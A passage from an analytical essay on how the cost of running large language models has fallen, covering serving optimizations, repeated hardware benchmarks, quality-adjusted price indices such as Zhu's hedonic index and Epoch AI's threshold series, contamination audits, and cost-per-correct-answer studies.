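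Lower precision can also make answers worse. In the same tests, DeepSeek-R1 scored very slightly higher with 8-bit than with 4-bit numbers on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. This small gap is weak evidence that 4-bit numbers preserve accuracy, because GSM8K is easy for current models and engineers often use popular benchmarks like it to calibrate the conversion to lower precision. NVIDIA says the accuracy of its own 4-bit format is comparable to that of higher-precision formats.

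Developers now do some of this work themselves. DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model with 4-bit weights in the experts and 8-bit weights in the attention layers. A provider that serves the model as released already gets the benefit of quantization, so any later test that starts from this version will not measure that gain.

### Smaller caches and sparser attention

In the original design of attention, every attention head (one of many units in a layer that look up earlier text in parallel) has its own set of keys and values. Grouped-query attention lets several heads share one set. Llama 3 70B has 64 heads per layer but only 8 sets, which cuts its cache to an eighth of the size. With 64 sets, each token would take 2.6 megabytes, and the single H100 in the example would have room for 3 users instead of 30.

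Multi-head latent attention, the design behind DeepSeek-V3's small cache, stores one compressed vector per token, from which the model can recover the keys and values. According to SemiAnalysis, this reduces the work in decode but adds computation in prefill. It therefore suits reasoning models that write long answers better than coding agents that read far more than they write. Most leading open-weight models of 2026, including DeepSeek V4 and GLM 5.2, use designs based on grouped queries, though Moonshot's Kimi K3 does not.

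At 100,000 tokens, even the grouped-query cache of the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 33 gigabytes per user. With sparse attention, a small index first picks out the earlier tokens most likely to matter, and the model reads only those. If the index picked 2,000 of the 100,000 tokens, the model would read 0.7 gigabytes instead of 33. This saves reading time, but the server still has to hold the full cache in memory unless the design also compresses it.

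Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary of the text. Kimi K3 uses it in three of every four attention layers, so only a quarter of them need a cache that grows with the text. But a fixed-size summary is difficult to reuse for a request that shares only part of the text. To make prefix caching work, vLLM saves a copy of the summary every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt. Memory use therefore still grows with text length in practice, as SemiAnalysis points out.

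A provider can page the cache of any model, but developers choose the attention design before training, and it is hard to change afterward. The savings from these designs therefore come with new models rather than as gains on old ones.

### Mixture-of-experts models and wide parallelism

In a large batch, different tokens go to different experts, so the chips that run a mixture-of-experts model read nearly all its parameters. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for one token. Reading all the parameters takes 31 times as long as reading only the active ones, but the arithmetic for each user stays the same. The batch must therefore be about 31 times larger to keep the arithmetic units busy, which means more than 9,000 users instead of 300.

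Providers reach batches of this size by spreading the experts over many chips, a method called wide expert parallelism. Patel and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has about 670 billion parameters. When 32 chips share one copy of the model, they read about 670 billion parameters per pass in total, or about 21 billion each. Five separate groups of eight chips would read five full copies, or 3.35 trillion parameters in total. Sharing a copy requires fast links because every token must travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. Chips within an NVL72 rack exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 50 to 100 over an ordinary data-centre network.

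The advantage of a GB200 NVL72 rack over an eight-chip B200 server depends heavily on how fast each user receives tokens. At 60 tokens a second per user, each chip in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a chip in the server. At 130 tokens a second, the rack had almost no advantage, because batches were small enough for eight chips to handle.

### Separating prefill from decode

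When a long prompt arrives, a server that processes prompts and generates answers on the same chips has to pause the answers it is generating for other users. Disaggregated serving gives each phase its own group of chips and sends the finished cache from the prompt group to the answer group. Engineers can then tune each group for its own bottleneck. On Llama 3.1 405B, when fast responses were required, NVIDIA reports nearly 50% more throughput per chip from a GB200 NVL72 with disaggregated serving than from a B200 server that ran both phases together. The two systems differ, so part of the gain may come from the GB200 system's faster links rather than from disaggregation.

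Patel and colleagues found that disaggregation raised the total throughput of NVIDIA chips at almost all speeds. On AMD's MI355X, it helped only at low speeds and large batches and could otherwise reduce throughput, probably because AMD's kernels for it were immature.

### Speculative decoding and multi-token prediction

The gain from speculative decoding depends on how many of the draft model's tokens the large model accepts. Suppose it accepts each proposed token with probability a, independently of the others, and stops at the first one it rejects. It always adds one token of its own. With k proposed tokens, the average number of tokens per pass is

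1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ

For a = 0.8 and k = 3, this is 2.95. When memory bandwidth limits speed, checking four positions takes about as long as producing one token, so each user's answer arrives almost three times as fast.

Many recent models replace the separate draft model with multi-token prediction, in which extra output layers propose the next few tokens. The developer has to train these layers together with the model. Patel and colleagues found that multi-token prediction cut the cost of running DeepSeek-R1 with 4-bit weights from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens, or 4.4x, with no significant loss of accuracy. The reduction is probably this large because each pass produces more tokens and because each user needs fewer passes per second, which lets the provider serve a larger batch at the same speed per user.

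### Why the gains don't multiply

Speculative decoding and batching both use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle while the chip reads memory, so capacity used by one is unavailable to the other. The table below shows this for the 70-billion-parameter model, with three proposed tokens and an acceptance rate of 80%. It excludes the cache and the resources used to propose tokens.

| Users in the batch | Tokens per second, ordinary decoding | Tokens per second, speculative decoding | Gain |
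|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 141 | 2.95x |
| 75 | 3,600 | 10,600 | 2.95x |
| 150 | 7,200 | 10,600 | 1.5x |
| 300 | 14,400 | 10,600 | 0.74x |

With 75 users, checking four positions for each user fills the chip's arithmetic capacity. Adding more users doesn't increase output, and at about 220 users speculative decoding begins to reduce it because the chip spends time on proposals that it then rejects. This chip can deliver a gain of at most 300x, less than the 885x obtained by multiplying the separate gains from batching (300x) and speculative decoding (2.95x).

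Measurements agree with the direction of this result. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, found that on the MI355X multi-token prediction increased output severalfold at a given speed per user, but tended to make results worse when total throughput was high. In mixture-of-experts models, the proposed tokens may need different experts, so checking them means reading more weights, which reduces the saving.

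Some methods reinforce each other. In the example with 30 users, the chip reads 70 gigabytes of weights and 10 of cache on each pass. Halving the weights makes a pass 1.78x faster, and halving the cache makes it 1.07x faster. Doing both makes it 2x faster, slightly more than the product of the two speedups, because the cache is a larger share of the data read once the weights are halved. Whether a second method adds more or less than it would alone depends on which resource the first one saves.

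The software also has to support the combination. Patel and colleagues report that disaggregation, wide expert parallelism and 4-bit weights each worked reasonably well on AMD's MI355X. But when engineers combined disaggregation with 4-bit weights, many chips working together did worse at higher speeds than a single server, the opposite of what theoretical models predicted. Vendors' figures for combined methods also need a known baseline. *Nvidia says software cuts DeepSeek V4 token costs fivefold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that NVIDIA claims up to 20x over "a baseline setup" for combining disaggregation, wide parallelism, 4-bit numbers and multi-token prediction. NVIDIA also claims up to 15x for one speculative decoding method alone. Multiplying such maxima would give savings that no provider has achieved.

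### The same model on the same chip over time

Repeated tests of one model on one chip avoid the problem of stacking, because they measure the combined effect of all the software changes. The best-established source is MLPerf Inference, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Chipmakers and cloud companies submit results about every six months, under fixed rules on accuracy and response time. In the "offline" scenario all the requests are available at the start, while in the "server" scenario they arrive over time and each must meet a response-time limit. The tests change often, and only tests that return unchanged can be compared across versions. According to MLCommons (2026), five of the eleven data-centre tests in version 6.0 were new or updated.

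NVIDIA gives per-chip results for the GB300 NVL72 in versions 5.1 (September 2025) and 6.0 (April 2026). Lambda, a cloud company, compared its own result on a B200 server with the best earlier result on the same hardware. The other two sources in the table are InferenceX's tests of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last column shows the annual rate each gain would imply if it continued for a full year.

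| Model and chip | Period | Software-only gain | Implied annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, GB300, server | 7 months | 2.77x | 6x |
| DeepSeek-R1, GB300, offline | 7 months | 1.68x | 2.5x |
| Llama 3.1 405B, GB300, server | 7 months | 1.52x | 2.1x |
| Llama 3.1 405B, GB300, offline | 7 months | 1.21x | 1.4x |
| Llama 3.1 8B, B200 | 7 months | up to 1.09x | 1.2x |
| DeepSeek-R1, H200 | 4 months | none | 1x |
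| DeepSeek-R1, B200 | 4 months | up to 2x | 8x |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, B200 | 6 weeks | 1.7x | about 100x |

The server results improved more than the offline ones because they had more room to improve. For DeepSeek-R1, the server result rose from half the offline result to 82% of it in seven months. For Llama 3.1 405B, the share rose from 76% to 96%. Much of the gain therefore came from meeting the speed limit with less loss of throughput. NVIDIA credits faster kernels, merging several kernels into one, and dividing the attention work more evenly between chips. The 2.77x gain also starts from the GB300's first appearance in the benchmark, when its software was new.

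Progress continued in version 6.1, from September 2026. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* claims software gains of up to 1.6x since version 6.0, and Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports that Intel improved its results by up to 36%. Both figures are best cases, and companies choose which systems to submit.

Many headline figures from MLPerf combine gains from software with gains from new chips. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) reports that the best systems on Llama 2 70B improved by as much as 50% in six months from both sources together. electrikman.ru's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026) cites MLCommons as saying that the best server result per chip on DeepSeek-R1 rose 5.7x in a year. If the GB300 set the best result in both earlier rounds, software on that chip accounts for 2.77x, and the remaining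 2.1x comes from a newer chip generation and further software work. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* attributes NVIDIA's 2.7x gain to software and AMD's 3.1x gain to a new generation of chips.

SemiAnalysis runs its tests much more often. It started its InferenceMAX benchmark, later renamed InferenceX, in October 2025. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceMAX* explains that new software versions can be days apart, so the firm wanted to avoid relying on results from a fixed date, which quickly become outdated. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* adds that companies often enter conventional benchmarks with software written for the benchmark itself. InferenceX has used publicly available software and measures throughput over a range of speeds per user.

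Patel and colleagues found no change over four months in DeepSeek-R1's performance on the H200, an older chip whose software was already close to the theoretical peak. On the newer B200, throughput doubled at some speeds over about the same time. Gains on a fixed chip have a limit, and the size of any further gains depends on how well engineers already use the hardware.

Optimization starts again with each new model. Shan and colleagues followed DeepSeek V4 Pro from its release in April 2026. On the B200 with vLLM, at 50 tokens a second per user, throughput rose from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt in six weeks. With a constant power allowance of 2.17 kilowatts per chip, that is a rise from about 650 to 1,085 tokens a second per chip. On AMD's MI355X, throughput rose more than 100-fold in 26 days, but on the first day the chip could deliver only 1 or 2 tokens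 a second to each user. Most of that gain came from replacing slow substitute code with proper kernels, and part came from switching the experts from 8-bit to 4-bit weights.

Speed tests also need to check that the output is correct. NVIDIA's serving program initially stopped with an error on V4 Pro because one kernel was written for a smaller model width. Engineers removed the error message without fixing the kernel, and for more than a week the program produced invalid text on its default settings. A test that only counted tokens would have recorded this as normal output. InferenceX now runs an accuracy check alongside its representative speed tests, though at the time of Patel and colleagues' article the check used only GSM8K.

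The early gains don't compound from one model to the next. Suppose every new model starts at a third of the speed its chip could reach, and engineers close the gap within two months. Each release would show a 3x software gain, but well-tuned servers would be no more efficient from year to year. Models and chips with mature software are a better guide to a lasting trend. For them, the table implies improvement of between 1x (no change) and about 2x a year, though that range comes from only a few tests, each covering less than a year.

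Artificial workloads may also understate what providers save. Prefix caching can remove most of the prefill for a coding agent, but InferenceX's standard tests turn it off and use random text. AgentX is an attempt to measure coding-agent use.

The tests also keep the model fixed and count tokens, so they leave out the savings from switching to a smaller model or using fewer tokens per answer, which is a larger omission. In September 2025 the most popular MLPerf test, with 24 submitters, still used Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. Suppose a provider replaces a 70-billion-parameter model with an equally capable one that is half the size and needs half as many tokens per answer. The compute per answer falls to about a quarter, but a test that still uses the old model would record none of that saving.

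## Price records: the cost per token at constant quality

Unlike engineering tests, price records include what users save by switching to newer, smaller models. Providers publish their prices, and the Internet Archive keeps old copies of many pricing pages. But the models on sale improve every few months, so researchers need a way to hold quality constant when they compare prices over time. Studies that follow the cheapest model above a set benchmark score mostly find that prices fall by about 10x a year or more, while studies that average over the whole market find falls of roughly 1.4x to 2.4x a year.

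### The cheapest model above a set score

The threshold method measures the price per token of a fixed level of capability. For each date, the researcher finds the lowest price any seller charges for a model that reaches a set benchmark score. This price can fall when a seller cuts the price of a qualifying model or when a cheaper model first reaches the score.

In *Welcome to LLMflation*, Appenzeller (2024) applied the method to scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only model on sale that scored 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Llama 3.2 3B reached the same score for $0.06, a fall of 1,000x, or 10x a year. At a score of 83, the price fell about 62x between March 2023 and November 2024, or about 12x a year. Appenzeller looked only at models from OpenAI,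 Anthropic and Meta, so cheaper ones may have existed. He also warns that developers can train models on the benchmark, by accident or on purpose.

Stanford University's *AI Index 2025* reports that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens in about two years. Epoch AI's data shows the same two prices 22 months apart, which means the price fell by a factor of about 22 per year.

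In March 2025, Epoch AI published a broader study of six benchmarks, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, by Cottier, Snodin and colleagues. Each time a model set a record on a benchmark, the researchers took its score as a new threshold and listed the successive lowest prices for models at or above it. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell by 40x a year. Across all benchmarks and thresholds, prices fell by 9x to 900x a year, with a median of 50x.

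The table below gives five of these series. The fitted rates are recalculated from Epoch AI's data.

| Benchmark and level | First price | Last price | Period | Number of prices | Fitted rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding), GPT-3.5 Turbo | $3.25 | $0.12 | 18 months | 6 | 9x |
| MMLU, GPT-3 | $60 | $0.07 | 34 months | 9 | 12x |
| MMLU, GPT-3.5 | $20 | $0.07 | 22 months | 7 | 16x |
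| GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 | $37.50 | $0.12 | 21 months | 6 | 40x |
| GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o | $7.50 | $0.12 | 7 months | 4 | 900x |

The rates also depend on the fitting method, because a fitted line doesn't have to pass through the first and last prices. For GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, the price fell from $37.50 to $0.12, which is about 26x a year from the endpoints alone and 40x from the fit. For GPT-3.5's level on MMLU, the rate is 22x from the endpoints and 16x from the fit.

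### Why the fastest rates are fragile

The lowest price for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell about 62x in seven months. The annual rate of 900x is an extrapolation that extends this pace for another five months.

Most of the 62x came from Phi 4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft that cut the lowest price from $2.19 to $0.12. It scored 53%, the same as GPT-4o, while Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own scores on this benchmark at about 3 percentage points. If Phi 4 had scored one point lower, the next models to qualify would have been DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, and the same fit would give about 150x a year. The series also overlap heavily, with Phi 4 as the last and cheapest model in 9 of the 21, so its low price raises many of the rates at once.

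Scarcity at the start of a series has a similar effect. Epoch AI's thresholds come from record-setting models, so each series begins when only one model, usually large and expensive, can reach the score. The price drops steeply once rivals and smaller versions arrive, and a short series consists mostly of this first drop. The price for GPT-3.5's score on MMLU fell tenfold in its first three months, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo, and then fell at about 8x a year over the following 19 months.

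Scarcity probably isn't the whole explanation, because prices for older levels of performance also fell faster in 2024. When Epoch AI's researchers excluded data from before January 2024, the median rate of price decline rose from 50x to 200x a year, and the rate also rose for levels that models had reached earlier. They see this as a recent acceleration but are less sure that the fastest drops will persist. They also note that developers seem to have tuned their models to benchmarks more often since 2024, which would let cheap models pass a threshold without being as useful as the model that set it.

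### Matched-model and hedonic indices

The threshold method tracks one model at a time, the cheapest that meets a given quality threshold. To separate growth in AI use from changes in its price, a statistical agency needs an average across all models on sale. Economists have two standard ways to calculate this average, which can give very different results when quality improves through new products.

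Suppose a company sells three models, one after another. Each launches at $10 per million tokens and falls to $9 by the end of the year, when the next one replaces it. The models score 1, 2 and 3 on some scale of capability. Elsewhere in the market, each additional point of capability doubles the price at any given date.

| Model | On sale | Capability | Launch price | Final price | Launch price adjusted to capability 1 |
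|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Year 1 | 1 | $10 | $9 | $10 |
| B | Year 2 | 2 | $10 | $9 | $5 |
| C | Year 3 | 3 | $10 | $9 | $2.50 |

A matched-model index follows each model's own price over time. It includes the fall from $10 to $9 within each year, but shows no change at the switch from A to B because no model has a price on both dates. The index therefore falls by 10% a year, a factor of 1.11.

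A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how price depends on capability among models on sale at the same time. It then removes the part of each price change that is due to a change in capability. For example, if each extra point of capability doubles the price, and model B launches a year after model A at the same price but with one more point, then the index of price at constant quality halves over that year.

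The matched-model index would have recorded this if the company had kept A on sale and cut its price to $5 when B arrived. But sellers of proprietary models tend to leave the prices of older models unchanged, according to *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found in 2018 that the official matched-model index for microprocessors similarly understated the fall in prices once chipmakers stopped repricing their existing chips.

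The hedonic result depends on the price gradient, which is how much the price rises with each extra point of capability. If the gradient were 20% instead of 100%, the same three models would imply that prices fell by only 1.2x a year.

### A hedonic index for 2025 and 2026

The most detailed index of this kind is in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026, revised in November). Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived web pages, and matched them to a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. The matched data cover 500 models that generate text and code. Like Epoch AI, Zhu weights input and output prices three to one.

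No single benchmark covers every model, so Zhu estimates one capability number for each model from all its scores:

ln(s/(1 − s)) = a(θ − d) + error

Here, s is the model's score as a proportion, θ is its capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Ten benchmarks, the "anchors", have enough scores for models from both before and after July 2024 to link old models to new ones. Zhu fits the anchors first and then places the other benchmarks on the scale they define.

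The price regression is

ln p = α + βθ + δₜ + error

where p is a model's posted price in month t, β is the price gradient and δₜ is the price level in that month at constant capability. Zhu repeats the regression in overlapping 13-month windows, because the gradient changes. In one version of the estimates it fell by half, from 1.24 to 0.63.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the hedonic index fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). In log points, the fall was 0.51 a year (0.11 to 0.89). Matched-model indices fell by only 7% a year, or 0.07 log points, over the same months.

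Zhu also splits the movement of the index into two parts:

change in index = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

The average log list price of the models on sale rose slightly, by 0.07 a year, while the models became much more capable on average. Subtracting 0.58 a year for the capability gain, valued at the price gradient, gives the fall of 0.51 in log price at constant quality.

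The estimated fall in price depends on how Zhu allows for error in the capability estimates. The method Zhu chose in advance draws 20 plausible capability values for each model and combines the results. Because the draws use no information about prices, they weaken the measured link between price and capability, to 61% of its size at the median, which makes the estimated fall smaller. Regression calibration instead pulls uncertain estimates toward the average for models that entered the market in the same month. A third method ignores the error. Zhu doesn't know which is right. The table gives the annual fall in log points under each method, with the 95% interval and equivalent factor, and repeats the estimates without six suspect anchors.

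| Treatment of error | All ten anchors | Without the six suspect anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible draws | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89), 1.7x | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79), 1.4x |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07), 2.1x | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71), 1.4x |
| Error ignored | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19), 2.4x | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72), 1.5x |

The fall was also uneven, with half of it occurring in February and September 2025. Zhu attributes 34% of the February movement to the arrival of DeepSeek-R1 and 13% to OpenAI's o3-mini, and 43% of the September movement to GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. In both months, price changes on models already on sale barely moved the index. Starting the period one month later, after the February step, lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

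From January to July 2026, the index rose by a net 0.05 log points, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. At the average rate for the whole period, it would have fallen by about 0.30, which is outside the interval. This is evidence of a real slowdown, though seven months is a short time in a market where a single release can move the index by about a tenth.

Zhu's data also allow a rough comparison with the threshold method. The lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell by 0.46 log points a year, or 1.6x. For models above the 75th percentile, it fell by 0.84 log points a year, or 2.3x, though this figure ranges from 0.22 to 1.45 depending on which capability values Zhu draws. Both rates are far below Epoch AI's, although they also track the cheapest model. One possible reason is that 14 models already cleared the lower threshold at the start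 and 7 cleared the higher one, so neither level was as rare as one a record-setting model had just reached. Another is that the data cover a different period, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

### The contamination audit

If a model has trained on a benchmark's questions, its score overstates its capability. Zhu looked for signs of this by testing whether models from some periods scored higher on a benchmark than their overall capability would predict.

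The planned test compares models released before and after a benchmark's publication, but it couldn't be run for seven of the ten anchors because those benchmarks are older than nearly all the models. A backup test, which groups models by release year, could be run on nine anchors and flagged six: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC (a set of science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI). The results are consistent with contamination but don't prove it, since models from different years also differ in other ways.

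Zhu then rebuilt the capability scale without the six. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two scales. But the estimated rate of price decline more than halved, from 0.89 to 0.38 log points a year without correcting for measurement error in capability, and from 0.75 to 0.35 with regression calibration.

A price index depends on the distances between models, so it can change this much even when their ranking doesn't. Suppose two models on sale at the same time differ in price by a factor of two. If a scale puts them one point apart, each point of capability multiplies the price by 2, but if it puts them two points apart in the same order, each point multiplies the price by only 1.41. If new models then gain one point in a year on either scale, the constant-quality price falls by 2x on the first scale or 1.41x on the second. In Zhu's data, removing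 the six anchors left the average gain in capability almost unchanged but cut the median price gradient from 1.00 to 0.48.

With Zhu's preferred treatment, the rate drops by only 0.17, and the interval for the drop (−0.32 to 0.67) includes zero, so this treatment doesn't establish a slowdown. Even so, the audit weakens the case for a large fall. On the central estimates, the hedonic index without the suspect anchors still falls about five times as fast as matched models, but all three versions are consistent with the two falling at the same rate. The audit also can't show that the remaining four anchors are clean.

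Contamination can also bias threshold studies. Appenzeller used MMLU, and Epoch AI's best-known rates come from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. If newer, cheaper models have inflated scores on these benchmarks, they cross the thresholds too early, and prices appear to fall faster than they really do.

### The OECD index and price tiers

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index also fell slowly over an earlier period, so the late period of Zhu's study doesn't fully explain its slow rates. *Developments in artificial intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) describes the index. Zhu reports that it fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 0.88 log points (2.4x) a year. Over almost the same months, the lowest price for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell by 40x a year, according to Epoch AI. The comparison isn't exact, because the OECD index also covers output other than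 text and code, and weights the different kinds by an assumed pattern of demand. But the gap is so large that most of it probably arises because the OECD index averages over the market, while Epoch AI's figure follows the cheapest model at one level of performance.

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) asks whether cheap and expensive models follow different price trends. Du compiled 62 prices by hand for 2020 to 2026, divided the models into tiers and fitted a steady rate of decline to each tier.

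| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Halving time | Rate per year | Share of price variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 1.9x | 19% |
| Middle | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 1.6x | 31% |
| Flagship | over $5 | 3.59 years | 1.2x | 3% |

These rates don't hold quality constant. A flagship model of 2026 is far more capable than one of 2024, so flagship prices can stay flat while the price of the older model's capabilities falls steeply. Because the tiers are defined by price, cutting a flagship model from $8 to $4 moves it out of the tier instead of lowering the tier's prices. Du also applies the tier boundaries inconsistently. The main example of a middle-tier decline starts with GPT-4 at $30, six times the tier's upper limit. With so few prices and such weak fits, the study shows little more than that the most expensive models on sale haven't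 become much cheaper.

Du also looks for a date when the trend changed and finds the strongest break in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14 per million input tokens. The reported p-value of 0.005 is too low, because Du tried many dates and kept the one with the strongest result. But the timing agrees with Epoch AI's finding that prices fell faster in 2024. Du attributes the change to competition, which would mean that part of the fall came from thinner margins rather than lower costs.

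### What list prices leave out

All these studies use list prices, but many customers pay less because providers offer discounts for requests that can wait, for committed spending, and through private contracts with large companies. Actual prices may have fallen faster or more slowly than list prices, depending on whether these discounts grew or shrank over time. Zhu found no public record that would show which happened. Even the list price can be ambiguous. One model in Zhu's data had three prices at release: its developer's discounted launch price, an aggregator's record of the developer's standard price, and resellers' prices.

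Providers also charge less for input that they can reuse from a cache. Suppose the list price is $3 per million input tokens, cached tokens cost $0.30, and a coding agent gets 90% of its input from the cache. The agent's user pays $0.57 per million on average, about a fifth of the list price. A price record based on the $3 would leave out this saving and any later gain from a higher share of cached input.

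Zhu's main index gives little-used and popular models the same weight. Zhu could test the effect of usage for only 56 models, using 2025 data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. Weighting by tokens used raised the estimated fall in price from 1.94 to 3.07 log points a year, or from about 7x to 22x. Users moving quickly to better-value models could produce this pattern. But even the unweighted factor for these 56 models was about four times the factor for the full set, so they aren't typical. The size of the effect on the whole market is unknown.

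List prices also don't account for the number of tokens a model uses. Epoch AI excluded reasoning models from its study because they use many more tokens. For six of its trends, it also checked the total cost of running the benchmark, which had fallen at similar rates to the price per token. In the trend with the largest difference, total cost fell 200x a year and price per token fell 400x a year.

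Zhu's index includes reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which contributed much of its fall in February 2025. The index counts their extra capability as a gain in quality but omits the cost of the extra tokens that users pay for, so it probably overstates how much cheaper a finished task became. Zhu withdrew an earlier estimate of the price per task because it applied token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to every earlier month.

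## Benchmark cost studies: the price of reaching a fixed score

Price per token is a fair guide to the cost of a task only if models use similar numbers of tokens, and reasoning models use far more than others. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that across seven benchmarks run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 produced over 44 million tokens and GPT-4o about 5.5 million. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1 and $10 for GPT-4o. With six times the price per token and about eight times as many tokens, o1's output cost about 48 times as much.

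A model with a lower price per token can even cost more to run. Google's Gemini 3 Flash has a list price 78% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, yet it cost 22% more across nine kinds of task, so it must have used roughly five and a half times as many tokens. In pairwise comparisons of eight reasoning models on those tasks, the model with the lower list price cost more 21.8% of the time. The main cause was reasoning tokens, which providers bill as output even when users can't see them. On the same question, one model used up to 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens in one run as in another, so a reliable cost estimate requires several runs.

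Cost per task includes all these tokens, but researchers still have to hold quality constant, since a model that gives short, wrong answers is cheap per task. They have done this by dividing cost by the success rate, tracking the cheapest model at each score, or using regression to adjust for differences in score.

### Cost per correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, measure the expected cost of one correct answer. If a model succeeds on a problem with probability R and its attempts are independent, it needs 1/R attempts on average, so

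cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / R

They tested ten models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition. GPT-4o cost about 1 cent per attempt and got 14.6% right, so each correct answer cost 6.9 cents. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, cost about twice as much per attempt but got 77.1% right, which brought the cost of each correct answer down to 2.6 cents.

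The formula leaves out the cost of checking whether an answer is correct. If checking each attempt takes $1 of a person's time, a correct answer costs about $6.90 with GPT-4o and $1.30 with o3-mini, and the price of tokens has little effect on either figure.

Dividing average cost by average accuracy can also understate the cost of using a weak model, because retrying doesn't help with a problem the model can't solve. Llama 3.1 8B got 12.5% right at 0.02 cents per attempt, which works out to be about 15 times cheaper per correct answer than o3-mini, but it failed every attempt on most of the problems. Erol and colleagues therefore calculate cost-of-pass separately for each problem, take the cheapest option, and average over the problems to get what they call the frontier cost-of-pass. When no model can solve a problem, they assume that the user hires a human expert who always succeeds, at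 $20 per problem on AIME and $12 on MATH-500, another set of competition problems.

To measure progress, they added models in order of release, from May 2024 to early 2025, and fitted the curve

cost = a × e^(−bt) + c

The exponential term halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME. Gundlach and colleagues convert these to 24.5x and 3.23x a year.

The expert's fee dominates the average cost, so neither figure measures how fast a fixed score gets cheaper. With Llama 3.1 8B as the only model, an AIME problem cost $15.33 on average, which is the expert's fee on 23 of the 30 problems spread over all 30. With o3-mini as the only model, the average was $2.03, of which $2.00 came from the expert's fee on three problems and 3 cents from the model. A tenfold cut in o3-mini's price would have lowered the average by little more than 1%. The average falls mainly when a model solves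 a problem that previously needed the expert.

This average also fell faster than the fitted rate for AIME. It was $14.01 in May 2024, when only GPT-4o was available, and at most $2.03 after o3-mini's release at the end of January 2025. It therefore fell by a factor of at least 6.9 in under nine months, or about 15x a year. A curve that halves every 7.1 months could pass through both points only if c were about −$7, but a cost can't be negative.

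Progress was slower on tasks with many steps. Erol and colleagues also ran the models as customer-service agents on 16 airline and retail tasks from a benchmark called Tau-bench, where the human alternative cost $2.06. The frontier cost-of-pass fell from $1.22 to $0.73 over the same months, or about 2x a year. The estimate is rough because there were so few tasks, but it suggests that rates from mathematics problems may not apply to work that requires using tools and talking to customers.

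The study also tested whether users could lower the cost of a correct answer without a new model. Majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers, saved nothing on any of the six datasets because the cost of the extra attempts outweighed the gain in accuracy. Asking a model to estimate how many tokens it needs and then keep to that budget cut the frontier cost-of-pass by 67% on GSM8K and 50% on GPQA Diamond, but by only 0.2% on MATH-500.

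### The cheapest model at each coding score

Two coding benchmarks provide cost data that don't depend on an assumed human wage. WeirdML consists of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code, sees the result and tries again, up to five times. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024, reached the same score for $0.0014 per task, over 400 times less. Aider Polyglot has 225 programming exercises in six languages, but its cost data cover only about the year before summer 2025.

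For both benchmarks, one can follow the cheapest model at each score, in steps of five percentage points, and fit a line to the logarithm of its cost. The result depends heavily on the type of regression:

| Regression | WeirdML: halving time | WeirdML: rate per year | Aider Polyglot: halving time | Aider Polyglot: rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log cost on time | 2.37 months | 33x | 2.43 months | 31x |
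| Allowing for error in both | 1.99 months | 65x | 1.41 months | 365x |
| Time on log cost | 1.67 months | 146x | 1.03 months | 3,200x |

If the points lay exactly on a line, all three methods would give the same result. The first attributes all the scatter to cost and gives the slowest decline, while the third attributes it all to time and gives the fastest. The third method's halving time divided by the first's equals the share of variation that the line explains, which is about 70% for WeirdML and 42% for Aider Polyglot. The wide range for Aider Polyglot therefore reflects a loose fit over a short period.

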